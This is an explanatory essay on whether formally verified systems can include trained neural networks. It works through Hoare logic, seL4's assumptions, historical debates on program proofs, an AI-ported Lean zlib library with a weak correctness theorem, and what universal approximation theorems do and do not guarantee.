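# Can formal verification include neural networks that carry no formal guarantees?

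## Proofs, specifications and trained networks: the background

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip design or a larger machine meets a precisely written requirement. Makers of aircraft software use it to help get their code certified (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*), and Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use it too (Wing, 2020, *Trustworthy AI*). A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, and training proves nothing about its behaviour on other inputs. Engineers still put networks into cars, drones and medical devices, and they disagree about whether a proof can cover a system that contains one.

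An October 2025 exchange on the forum Hacker News covers much of the disagreement. Readers were discussing *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay from the programming newsletter Computer Things. One of them, js8, suggested that networks could help with requirements that nobody knows how to write down. Anyone who wants to prove that a paint program lets its user draw a rose first needs a definition of a rose, and a network trained to recognise roses could supply one. Another reader, empath75, replied that formal verification "is a pure logic problem" in which a proof shows that an expression follows from given axioms by the rules of logic, and "you can't just chuck a neural network into the mix". On this view, nobody has verified much about networks except that they multiply matrices and are universal approximators, meaning that some network comes arbitrarily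 close to any continuous function on a bounded region. A third reader objected that the hard part would now be proving that whatever the network accepts really is a rose. js8 conceded that this was an assumption, but argued that every proof about the world rests on such an assumption, and that checking the paint program against the network's idea of a rose is still better than checking it against a couple of sample drawings.

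Specialists are divided along similar lines. Leucker, in *Formal verification of neural networks?*, argues that machine learning is popular because the tasks people use it for have no formal specification, which makes traditional verification inappropriate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, called the numbers inside a model "completely intractable to reason about" in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods, takes a position between the two camps in the essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. Dougherty calls proving things about the learned component itself a "nonstarter", but suggests that an AI system could be required to prove that each piece of code it produces meets a specification before that code may run. On the other side, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional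 Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe how to build one proof around a network that controls a physical machine.

As sceptics point out, training a neural network produces a set of numbers without a theorem about them. Whether a verified system can still include the network depends on what, if anything, the system's proof must assume about it.

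### Axioms, rules and a three-line program

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. An inference rule permits a step from established statements to a new one. For instance, one rule permits the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A derivation is a finite chain of such steps leading from axioms to a statement. For example, the axioms x + 0 = x and x × 0 = 0, with the usual rule that equals may replace equals, are enough to derive x + y × 0 = x. The second axiom gives y × 0 = 0, so x + y × 0 equals x + 0, which equals x by the first axiom. Checking this chain requires only comparing each line with the list of axioms and rules, not insight into numbers, so a fairly small computer program, called a proof checker, can do it.

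In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, extended the method from arithmetic to programs. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Together they form a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here is a program of three lines, where ":=" means "now takes the value of":

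```
d := x − y
d := max(0, d)
m := d + y
```

Let the precondition be y ≥ 0, and let the postcondition be that m ≥ 0 and m ≥ x. Hoare's axiom for assignments works backwards. For a statement to be true of m after the line m := d + y, the same statement with d + y written in place of m must be true before it. So before the third line we need d + y ≥ 0 and d + y ≥ x. Passing back over the second line turns d into max(0, d), and passing back over the first turns that into max(0, x − y). What must hold at the start is therefore

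max(0, x − y) + y ≥ 0 and max(0, x − y) + y ≥ x.

The precondition guarantees both. The maximum is never negative, so adding a y of at least 0 keeps the sum at 0 or above. The maximum is also at least x − y, so adding y gives at least x. Two more of Hoare's rules complete the derivation. One chains the lines together, and the other allows a precondition to be stronger than necessary. The result covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which no amount of testing could. Without the precondition, the result would be false, since x = −8 and y = −5 give m = −5, which is negative.

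This program computes the larger of x and y, but the specification leaves that out. Specifications often cover only the part of a program's behaviour that someone cares about.

Loops need one more idea. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction: start with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The numbers change, but x = r + y × q stays true on every pass. A statement that each pass of a loop preserves is an invariant, and once someone has found it the rest of Hoare's proof is routine and takes twelve lines in all. Finding the invariant may take ingenuity, while checking it takes none. That makes it an example of a certificate, an object whose correctness others can check without trusting whoever produced it. (The proof also has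 a catch. With y = 0 the loop runs forever, and the theorem still stands, because P{Q}R promises a result only if the program finishes.)

For software of realistic size, nobody writes such proofs by hand. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) help a person build a proof by automating some of the work and then, as Urban and Miné explain, check every step with a small trusted core. Other tools search for the whole proof automatically. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that decides for every program whether it is correct, so every tool has limits. It may need human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to confirm a correct program. Verification tools are supposed to be sound, which means that whatever they prove is true in every situation where their premises hold. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the real system but that the proof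 does not establish, including the checker, the premises and the hardware.

### Weights, sums and ReLU

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and another number called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

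Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read. Three ReLU units receive x − y, y and −y, and the output adds the first two results and subtracts the third:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms always combine to y, so the network computes max(0, x − y) + y, exactly as the three-line program does. Bollig then shows a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results are close to the maximum, but at (−5, −5) all three units output 0, so the network returns only its final bias, 0.07, when the maximum is −5.

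An even smaller network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

At x = 0.2 the second unit receives −0.3 and outputs 0, so f(0.2) = 0.2. At x = 0.5 the second unit still outputs 0, so f(0.5) = 0.5. At x = 0.9 it outputs 0.4, so f(0.9) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The output equals the input up to 0.5 and remains 0.5 for larger inputs.

Training finds such numbers. Suppose the bias in the second unit of f were −0.4 instead of −0.5, and one training example paired the input 1 with the desired output 0.5. The network would return 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, a squared error of 0.01. Calculus shows that the slope of this error with respect to the bias is 0.2, so lowering the bias lowers the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a step size that the engineer chose beforehand and subtracts the result from the bias. With a step size of 0.5, the bias falls by 0.1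 to −0.5 and the output becomes 0.5. Training a large network involves the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights, using a great many examples.

Engineers then measure the error on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out that if few or no training examples resemble an input met in practice, the network's behaviour on that input is hard or impossible to predict. A good test score is evidence that the network will handle inputs like those in the test set, but it does not prove that it will.

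### A program that lacks a specification

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and the network is an ordinary computation made up of multiplications, additions and maximums. Albarghouthi (2021) writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that "neural networks are programs". He traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing, who proposed a simple kind of learning network in 1948 and proved a factorial program correct in 1949. Hoare's axiom for assignments applies to f as it does to the three-line program. Logic can therefore be applied to a network, and the difficulty is with the specification.

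Turing could prove his program correct because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi calls a full proof of correctness for such tasks unrealistic. Bollig adds that anyone who could write the definition down would probably not need the network. Both agree with Leucker on this, but they disagree with him about narrower properties, which people can write down. An engineer may require that a small change to an image leave its label unchanged, or that a collision-avoidance network turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the form that most such requirements take: for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. Here P is Hoare's precondition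 and Q is his postcondition, with the network f in place of the program. For the small network above, one such claim is that f(x) is at most 0.5 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. The three values computed earlier are consistent with this claim but do not prove it.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) propose avoiding much of the difficulty by specifying the whole system and leaving the learned part without a specification of its own. For example, it is easy to specify that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, and doing so does not require defining what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, which is very hard, or mentioning the network. The proof then also needs a description of the car's surroundings. Wing argues that for a learned model it needs an explicit statement about the data the model will receive too, since nobody expects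 a network to work on arbitrary data.

Daggitt and colleagues use the idea to split the proof. They write the system as W(S(N)), a network N inside conventional software S inside a model W of the physical world. In their running example, the network corrects the steering of a car in a crosswind, using noisy readings of the car's position, and the system requirement Φ is that the car never leaves the road. They work back from Φ to a property ψ of the network alone, an inequality that limits its steering output whenever the readings lie in a stated range. Two separate proofs then suffice. The first shows that N has property ψ, and the second shows that W(S(g)) satisfies Φ for every function g with property ψ. The second proof treats ψ as a contract, an assumption about one component that the proof of the whole uses as a premise. Because this proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, engineers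 who retrain the network need to redo only the first.

Contracts are one way to build a hybrid verified system, meaning a system with a proved property that contains or depends on a learned component. Some arrangements need no property of the network at all. In 2016, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Read (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, complained that neural networks never really "come up" with anything, because they only fit curves to data. McAllester (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, replied that networks could already propose expressions over a large vocabulary, and that people could use the results without understanding how the networks work. If a proof checker examines the proposal, a bad one costs only time. If the network instead supplies the definition of a rose, its errors pass straight into the meaning of the theorem. A learned component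 can take six positions:

- It can be the subject of the theorem, so that the specification describes the trained function itself, as the claim about f does.
- It can be a finder of proofs, whose proposed derivations an independent proof checker accepts or rejects.
- It can be the source of a certificate, such as an invariant, which a separate tool checks before any proof relies on it.
- It can be a guarded controller, whose chosen actions take effect only if a verified component, the guard, finds that they meet a proved safety condition.
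- It can be a sensor that turns camera images or other raw measurements into the values that verified software works with, as the vision system does in Wing's example of a self-driving car.
- It can be the source of premises, providing a definition or a model of the world that the proof takes as given, which is the position js8 had in mind for the rose classifier.

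## What a proof establishes about a running system

The Hacker News reader empath75 objected, in a comment about neural networks, that a proof shows only that an expression follows from given axioms. This is true of every proof about a program. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued over its consequences for programs with no learned components.

### From a derivation to a machine

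The earlier three-line program computes m = max(0, x − y) + y. A proof checker only compares the symbols in the program's derivation, so it would accept the same lines if "+" stood for some other operation.

Soundness connects the symbols to what they describe. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all of them are true, and a sound logic derives from the axioms only statements that are true in every model. The axioms x + 0 = x and x × 0 = 0 are true of the whole numbers and of the hours on a clock, where 0 stands for twelve and 9 + 5 makes 2. Their consequence x + y × 0 = x is therefore true of both, even if the person who derived it was thinking only of whole numbers.

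To conclude that the program will behave well on a particular machine, we must also assume that the machine satisfies the axioms. This is a claim about a physical object, and it can be false. Many computers store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and in many programming languages a result beyond one end of the range wraps round to the other end. If x is −2,147,483,648 and y is 1, the precondition y ≥ 0 holds, but x − y is one below the bottom of the range, so the machine stores 2,147,483,647 instead. Taking the maximum of that number and 0 leaves it unchanged. Adding y then goes past the top of the range, so m becomes −2,147,483,648, contrary to the theorem's conclusion that m is at least 0.

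The derivation contains no mistake, but one step assumes that the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. This machine's addition lacks that property, even though it satisfies x + 0 = x. An engineer can repair the proof by writing axioms for 32-bit arithmetic and adding a precondition that keeps the numbers small. The new axioms describe the machine better, but they still describe a chip that has no defects and has not overheated. Only measurement and experience can support the claim that the chip on the desk is like that. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares the situation with physics, where theorems about planets are really theorems about mathematical models of planets. People use the models to make predictions and then check those predictions.

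### The word "VERIFIED"

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the best-known early attack on program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem gradually, by hearing its proof from a colleague, refereeing it, restating it in their own terms and using it in other work, rather than by checking a formal derivation. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. *Social Processes* argued that nobody would discuss, referee, restate or reuse the 20,000-line verification of a 300-line input/output package, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

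People have proved substantial programs correct, relying on software to check proofs that no human wants to read. This undermines one part of De Millo and colleagues' earlier case. They thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and predicted that no real program would ever get the message "VERIFIED".

De Millo and colleagues make two other points that don't depend on who reads the proof. First, the requirement for a program starts out informal while the program is formal, so at some point somebody must get from one to the other informally. Second, a programmer who sees that a program is "VERIFIED" still "does not know within what limits it will work", or what will happen beyond them. They feared that such a programmer would remove safety margins, and cited the designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling run-time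 errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

The journal printed replies that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either can or cannot be derived from a set of axioms, whatever a community thinks of it, and that a program without a demonstration of its correctness is only a conjecture. Readers took this as a rebuttal. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had mainly wanted the journal to stop publishing algorithms without any argument that they worked. He also thought the original paper made some excellent observations but framed the debate as a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates.

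W. D. Maurer answered the paper almost quotation by quotation. He separated program correctness, which means that the program satisfies its specification, from specification correctness, which means that the specification is what the users wanted. Only program correctness can be proved, because "we have no way of proving what users want". Maurer replied that the limits are written into the precondition, and that a proper verifier prints the precondition and postcondition along with its verdict. He compared the bugs left in a verified program to a slowdown in which factory workers obey every rule to the letter. For instance, a payment program might post a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. He also anticipated the 32-bit problem, writing that a proof that ignores the machine's word size is incomplete until someone adds a proof about the machine code.

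De Millo and colleagues were not persuaded. They argued that if verifiers now claimed only to raise confidence, and no longer to deliver perfection, they had to show that proofs raised it as well as ordinary testing did. They said there was "absolutely no objective evidence" for this, which was a fair complaint in 1979.

### Fetzer's category error

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a method that completely guarantees how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

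In a letter printed as *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he had attacked a goal that nobody in the field held. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had both written as if they held it. He then drew a useful distinction between absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, and relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is inconclusive because it depends on premises that only experience can support.

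Hoare's 1969 paper contains both his axiom for assignments and the sentence that critics usually held against him. That sentence calls programming "an exact science" in which pure deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. Barwise left out part of the sentence when he quoted it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Hoare's claim was about running the program "in any given environment". With those words restored, the sentence can be read as a conditional, with the environment as its premise. Barwise answered that "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and that Fetzer's argument works against the sentence only on the physical reading.

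Barwise argued that both camps kept committing what he called the Fallacy of Identification, treating a mathematical model as if it were the thing it models. Once the two are kept apart, Fetzer's limit is the ordinary limit of applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge satisfies the equations for stress, but engineers use the equations anyway. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose reply Barwise discusses, argued that denying any link between a physical logic gate and its Boolean function was "tantamount to asserting the impossibility of physical science". They saw verification as a way to make very accurate predictions about programs running on computers.

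Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and understand them. He worried more about models of the rest of the world. A proof that a whole system does its job may need a model of the user, including what she believes about the program and whether she can use a mouse quickly. He considered modelling the computer "a piece of cake" by comparison.

### What seL4 takes for granted

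How long is the list of premises for a real system? seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code does what its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of the caches and the hardware were all correct, and wrote "we prove everything else". The project has since extended the proof and keeps an up-to-date list of premises in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

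| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions. |
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them properly, and they have no other effect on what the kernel does. |
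| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a consistent starting state. |
| Virtual memory | The developers have found every condition under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. |
| Devices with direct access to memory | There are none, or they never misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. |
| Side channels (for the secrecy proof only) | The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. |
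| Compiler and linker | They translate the C code correctly, unless a further proof covers the binary code. |
| Logic and proof checker | Higher-order logic is consistent, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked this proof correctly. |

Some of these premises are much safer than others. The developers consider an error in the logic or the checker very unlikely and advise anyone who is nervous to "be worried about the assumptions" instead. They admit that readers "have to trust us" about virtual memory, because the checker does not ensure that their list of conditions is complete. They know the premise about side channels is false, because the model omits timing leaks. The secrecy theorem is still true, but it covers only the channels in the model.

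The row on compilers shows how a proof can come to rely on a weaker assumption. In 2009 the whole compiler was part of the trusted base. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the binary code matches the C code, so a compiler bug can no longer go unnoticed. This check requires an accurate description of what each machine instruction does.

The specification is also part of the trusted base, although it isn't in the list. seL4's developers test code they have already proved correct, partly to check whether the kernel's interface is what they intended. Such a test can fail even if the proof is correct, and the failure would then be of Maurer's second kind, a mistake in the specification.

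### A compressor that does nothing

Specifications go wrong most easily by leaving things out, and in the extreme case they require nothing at all. Replying to Fetzer, Ladkin (2019, *Fetzer*) pointed out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that any program meets it. This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a program that runs on hardware, but it also shows that a program can be "verified" by a proof that establishes nothing about what it does.

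Real specifications can be closer to Ladkin's than they look. In June 2026 the developers of Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, presented a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing files. An AI system had converted the library, passed its test suite and proved a theorem about it. In ordinary notation, the theorem is that for every file x, every compression level and every output limit,

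decompress(compress(x, level), limit) = x, whenever the size of x is at most the limit.

Suppose someone replaces the library with two short functions. The new compress ignores the level and returns x unchanged. The new decompress returns its input, or reports an error if the input is larger than the limit. Then compress(x, level) is x, decompress(x, limit) is x because x fits within the limit, and the theorem holds for every file. The proof takes one line, but compress doesn't make any file smaller. The theorem would also hold if compress stored two copies of each file and decompress discarded the second.

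No program can satisfy the theorem and also make every file shorter, so the specification cannot simply add that requirement. There are eight files of three bits but only seven shorter ones (four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty file). If every three-bit file became shorter, at least two would share a compressed version, and decompression could not recover both. The same argument works for any length, since there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. People want a compressor to shorten the files they actually have, such as letters and photographs, and nobody has a formal definition of those. Requiring the output to follow zlib's published format would be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not guarantee shorter files, since the format allows blocks of uncompressed data.

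Liang (2026) reports in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* that Kim Morrison and the coding agent Claude Code built the Lean library over about two months in some 660 sessions, and that it handles the standard formats. The theorem rules out a serious kind of failure, in which a file comes back damaged. It doesn't show that the library makes files smaller, but a user can test that, for instance by compressing a few files.

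### Where the bugs were

Bugs in verified systems should turn up in the proof's premises and specification if those are its weak points, and mostly they have. The earliest large test involved CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. seL4's developers quote their finding that every compiler tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle stages. After about six years of processor time, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no wrong translations. They did find bugs in CompCert, but Paulson notes that these were in its unverified parts.

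Results for verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, were worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about how the verified code interacts with the unverified code around it.

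seL4's own record combines both patterns. Its developers report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of code and equipment that the proof takes for granted, including the boot code and the hardware, and others in versions of the kernel that nobody has verified. These figures come from the project itself. Even so, the verified and unverified versions share authors and much of their design, which makes this a better comparison than one between seL4 and some unrelated kernel. With the CompCert study, in which outsiders did the searching, it goes a long way towards supplying the evidence that De Millo and colleagues found missing.

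The Lean compression library went through a similar trial in the spring of 2026. Liang reports that 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs exposed a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and another in unverified archive-handling code, through which an attacker could make the program stop responding. When a write-up appeared on Hacker News under the title *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, in a thread that bumbledraven opened (2026), the commenter ctmnt objected to the title, since both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. That is correct, and little comfort to anyone whose program has crashed. (Checkers can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, which Lean's developers have since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof.)

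The phrase "proved this program correct" is too loose. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes replacing the similar phrase "formally verified software" with "formally verifying X properties of Y", accompanied by a list of what was proved and what was trusted. He argues that the loose wording used to do little harm. People who heard that seL4 or CompCert was verified could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the work took years, other experts reviewed it and the researchers' reputations depended on it. AI has removed that safeguard by making proofs much easier to produce. Keles guesses that it has increased the amount of "formally verified software" by a factor of perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine.

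Keles adds that a bug report is easier to trust than a theorem, because a person can reproduce the one case it describes, whereas a mistake in any definition or in the model of the machine can invalidate a theorem about all cases. Proving things about the compiled binary, as seL4's developers do, removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still relies on a description of the processor and often of the operating system. He also expects that some software will have no single definition of correctness. A database has clear requirements, while a user interface, like a car seat, has to suit the person using it. His proposal is close to Maurer's 1979 rule that a verifier should print its assumptions with its verdict, though Maurer wanted this to inform the programmer and Keles wants it because nobody else may ever have read the specification.

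### What the argument leaves for networks

The derivability argument is sound, and it applies to everything that runs. A proof about the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) or about the three-line program applies to the physical machine only if the chip does arithmetic as the axioms describe. Training helped choose the number 0.5, but the number's origin makes no difference to the derivation or the chip. Anyone who rejects proofs about networks because proofs establish only derivability must also reject the proof of seL4. To single out networks, empath75 would need a separate argument that there is nothing worth proving about them, such as the one Leucker makes about specifications.

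Proofs about physical systems are still useful despite this argument. A proof that a system is safe rules out every failure that could happen while its premises are true, so if the system turns out to be unsafe, at least one premise is false. In seL4, for example, if one program overwrites another's memory without permission, either a premise is false or someone set up the permissions incorrectly, and an investigator can ignore the 10,000 lines of verified code. Testing gives no such assurance. Paulson compares a program that has passed its tests to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

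A guarantee of this kind is useful only to the extent that its premises are true. A proof from contradictory premises rules out nothing, since every statement follows from a contradiction. A premise that is false in daily use is nearly as bad. Engineers therefore have to ask what evidence supports each premise, and a learned component can affect the answer.

In the 1979 debate, De Millo and colleagues pointed to numerical methods that engineers used to build aircraft and drill oil wells without any theory of why they worked. One of them, Reverse Cuthill-McKee, had for years far outperformed the standard version, though nobody had proved its advantage. De Millo and colleagues claimed that any program containing it was unverifiable. Maurer disagreed, writing that mathematicians often prove theorems that depend on unproved conjectures and that a program containing the method would be "provable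 up to a conjecture". The contract of Daggitt and colleagues works the same way, because the proof about the car holds for any network that has the property ψ.

A contract that concerns only numbers, as ψ does, is a mathematical statement about a fixed function. It may be provable, and if it is proved, it adds only the proving tool and the usual trust in the chip to the trusted base. Other contracts concern the physical world, for instance that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is there. This cannot be derived from the weights, because they contain no definition of a pedestrian. Like Barwise's model of the user, such a premise needs evidence from outside the proof, and that evidence is likely to be much weaker than the evidence that a processor can add.

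## What universal approximation theorems promise and what they leave out

The theorems behind empath75's remark about universal approximators date from around 1989. They describe what networks can represent but provide almost no information about any particular trained network.

### A network for every target and every error

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known version. Take any continuous function F of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any error ε greater than 0. Then there is a network N with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the inputs and the output) such that

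|N(x) − F(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

Cybenko's units apply a sigmoidal function, which approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very large ones. ReLU keeps growing, so it isn't sigmoidal, but the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 for negative x and stays at 0.5 from x = 0.5 onwards. Doubling it gives a sigmoidal function, so a pair of ReLU units can replace each of Cybenko's units, and the theorem also covers ReLU networks. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a similar theorem that also covers discontinuous targets, for which the network may be badly wrong on a small fraction of inputs. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that almost any kind of unit works unless it computes a polynomial. If every unit squares its input, for example, their weighted sum is quadratic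 however many units there are.

The theorem allows the network to depend on both the target function and the permitted error. Cybenko sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. He assumes that some continuous function can't be approximated arbitrarily well and derives a contradiction, which proves that a suitable network exists but doesn't give its weights.

For a simple target, anyone can write the network down. Let F(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. Mark the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and join the values of x² at neighbouring points with straight lines. The first line has slope 0.1 and each later one is steeper by 0.2, up to 1.9. A ReLU unit adds slope from a chosen point onwards, so ten units are enough:

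g(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.9).

Between neighbouring points a and a + 0.1, g(x) − x² = (x − a)(a + 0.1 − x). Neither factor is negative there, and the product is largest halfway, where it equals 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So g stays within 0.0025 of x² on the whole interval. A hundred units, spaced in the same way, would reduce the maximum error to 0.000025.

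At x = 3 the same network returns 4.8, but the true value is 9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 3 lies outside the region. If x were a car's speed and x² its braking distance in suitable units, g would predict little more than half the distance the car needs.

### Training, other inputs and the wrong target

Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Inadequate learning is easy to produce. Suppose an engineer wants the outputs of f for x between 0 and 1, and training can adjust only the bias of the second unit. The right bias is −0.5. If training starts from −1.2, the second unit receives a negative number for every x in the range, so it outputs 0, and small changes to the bias don't alter that. The slope of the error is therefore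 zero, and the training program leaves the bias at −1.2. The network still returns 1 at x = 1 instead of 0.5. Engineers have ways of making this less likely, but a universal approximation theorem cannot exclude it because the theorem doesn't cover training.

Training can also succeed on every example and leave the network wrong elsewhere. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can match any n outputs at any n distinct inputs. Someone who has n training examples and wonders about another input can add that input to the list, paired with any output whatever, and some network with n + 1 units fits all of them. Fitting the data therefore implies nothing, by itself, about the new input. For instance, adding the three units

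100 ReLU(x − 0.54) − 200 ReLU(x − 0.55) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.56)

to g changes nothing at the eleven marked points, but it raises the output at x = 0.55 from 0.305 to 1.305, where x² is 0.3025. A test would reveal the spike only if one of its inputs fell in an interval 0.02 wide.

Classification poses a further difficulty because the correct output jumps at the boundary between two classes, and a continuous network's output cannot jump. Cybenko concluded that the network must misclassify some points. He proved that their total volume can be made arbitrarily small, but noted that this result does not guarantee where they lie. For a single closed class, he also showed that some network is correct everywhere inside the class and everywhere beyond a chosen distance from it, which leaves only a thin shell in doubt. The location of errors matters for verification because a requirement usually covers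 every input in some region, and even a tiny volume of misclassified images can do harm if the camera takes any of them.

Finally, the theorem applies to every continuous target, including ones nobody should want. A network can reproduce braking distances measured on dry roads to within 0.0025 and still mislead drivers in the rain. Maurer's distinction between a correct program and a correct specification applies here unchanged.

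### Polynomials are universal approximators too

In 1885 Weierstrass proved that polynomials come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. Hornik and colleagues based their proof on a generalisation of his result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Although polynomials can approximate so many functions, we can still prove properties of a specific polynomial. For example, x² − 2x + 1.1 is positive for every x because it equals (x − 1)² + 0.1. Knowing only that a function is a polynomial is not enough to prove that it is positive.

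The same is true of networks. "Universal approximator" describes a family whose members can come close to any continuous function, so belonging to it guarantees very little about how a particular network behaves. But each network is one fixed function, and we can prove things about it individually. The proof that g stays within 0.0025 of x² uses g's weights, regardless of how they were obtained. Another short proof shows that g(x) = 1.9x − 0.9 for every x from 1 upwards, so g(3) is 4.8 instead of the correct 9.

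So trained networks lack guarantees because training doesn't ensure that they will have the property someone cares about, not because of universality. Once training ends, the network either has the property or doesn't, and a theorem can establish which.

### Networks that are easy to certify

A true property can still be hard to prove. Interval analysis, which takes little computation, replaces each input with a range and calculates ranges that are certain to contain every later value. It doesn't track how quantities depend on each other, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, which is correct but too wide to be of much use.

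*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) describes two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which is 1 for x below 0, 0 for x above 1, and 1 − x in between. For inputs from 0 to 1, interval analysis gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the other. Whether interval analysis can prove a property therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

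Their main theorem is that for every continuous target function on a closed, bounded region and every δ greater than 0, there is a single ReLU network that interval analysis can bound accurately on every box of inputs in the region. The lower and upper bounds are within δ of the target's true minimum and maximum on that box. When the box is a single point, this is the ordinary approximation theorem. The proof cuts the target into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. It limits each slice's output so that interval analysis adds an error of at most the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute to the error.

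It follows that any trained network has a counterpart that is about as accurate, and that interval analysis can prove almost as much robustness for the counterpart as an exact method could prove for the original. Baader and colleagues assume exact arithmetic on real numbers and put no limit on the counterpart's size. They prove that the counterpart exists but do not offer a way to train one.

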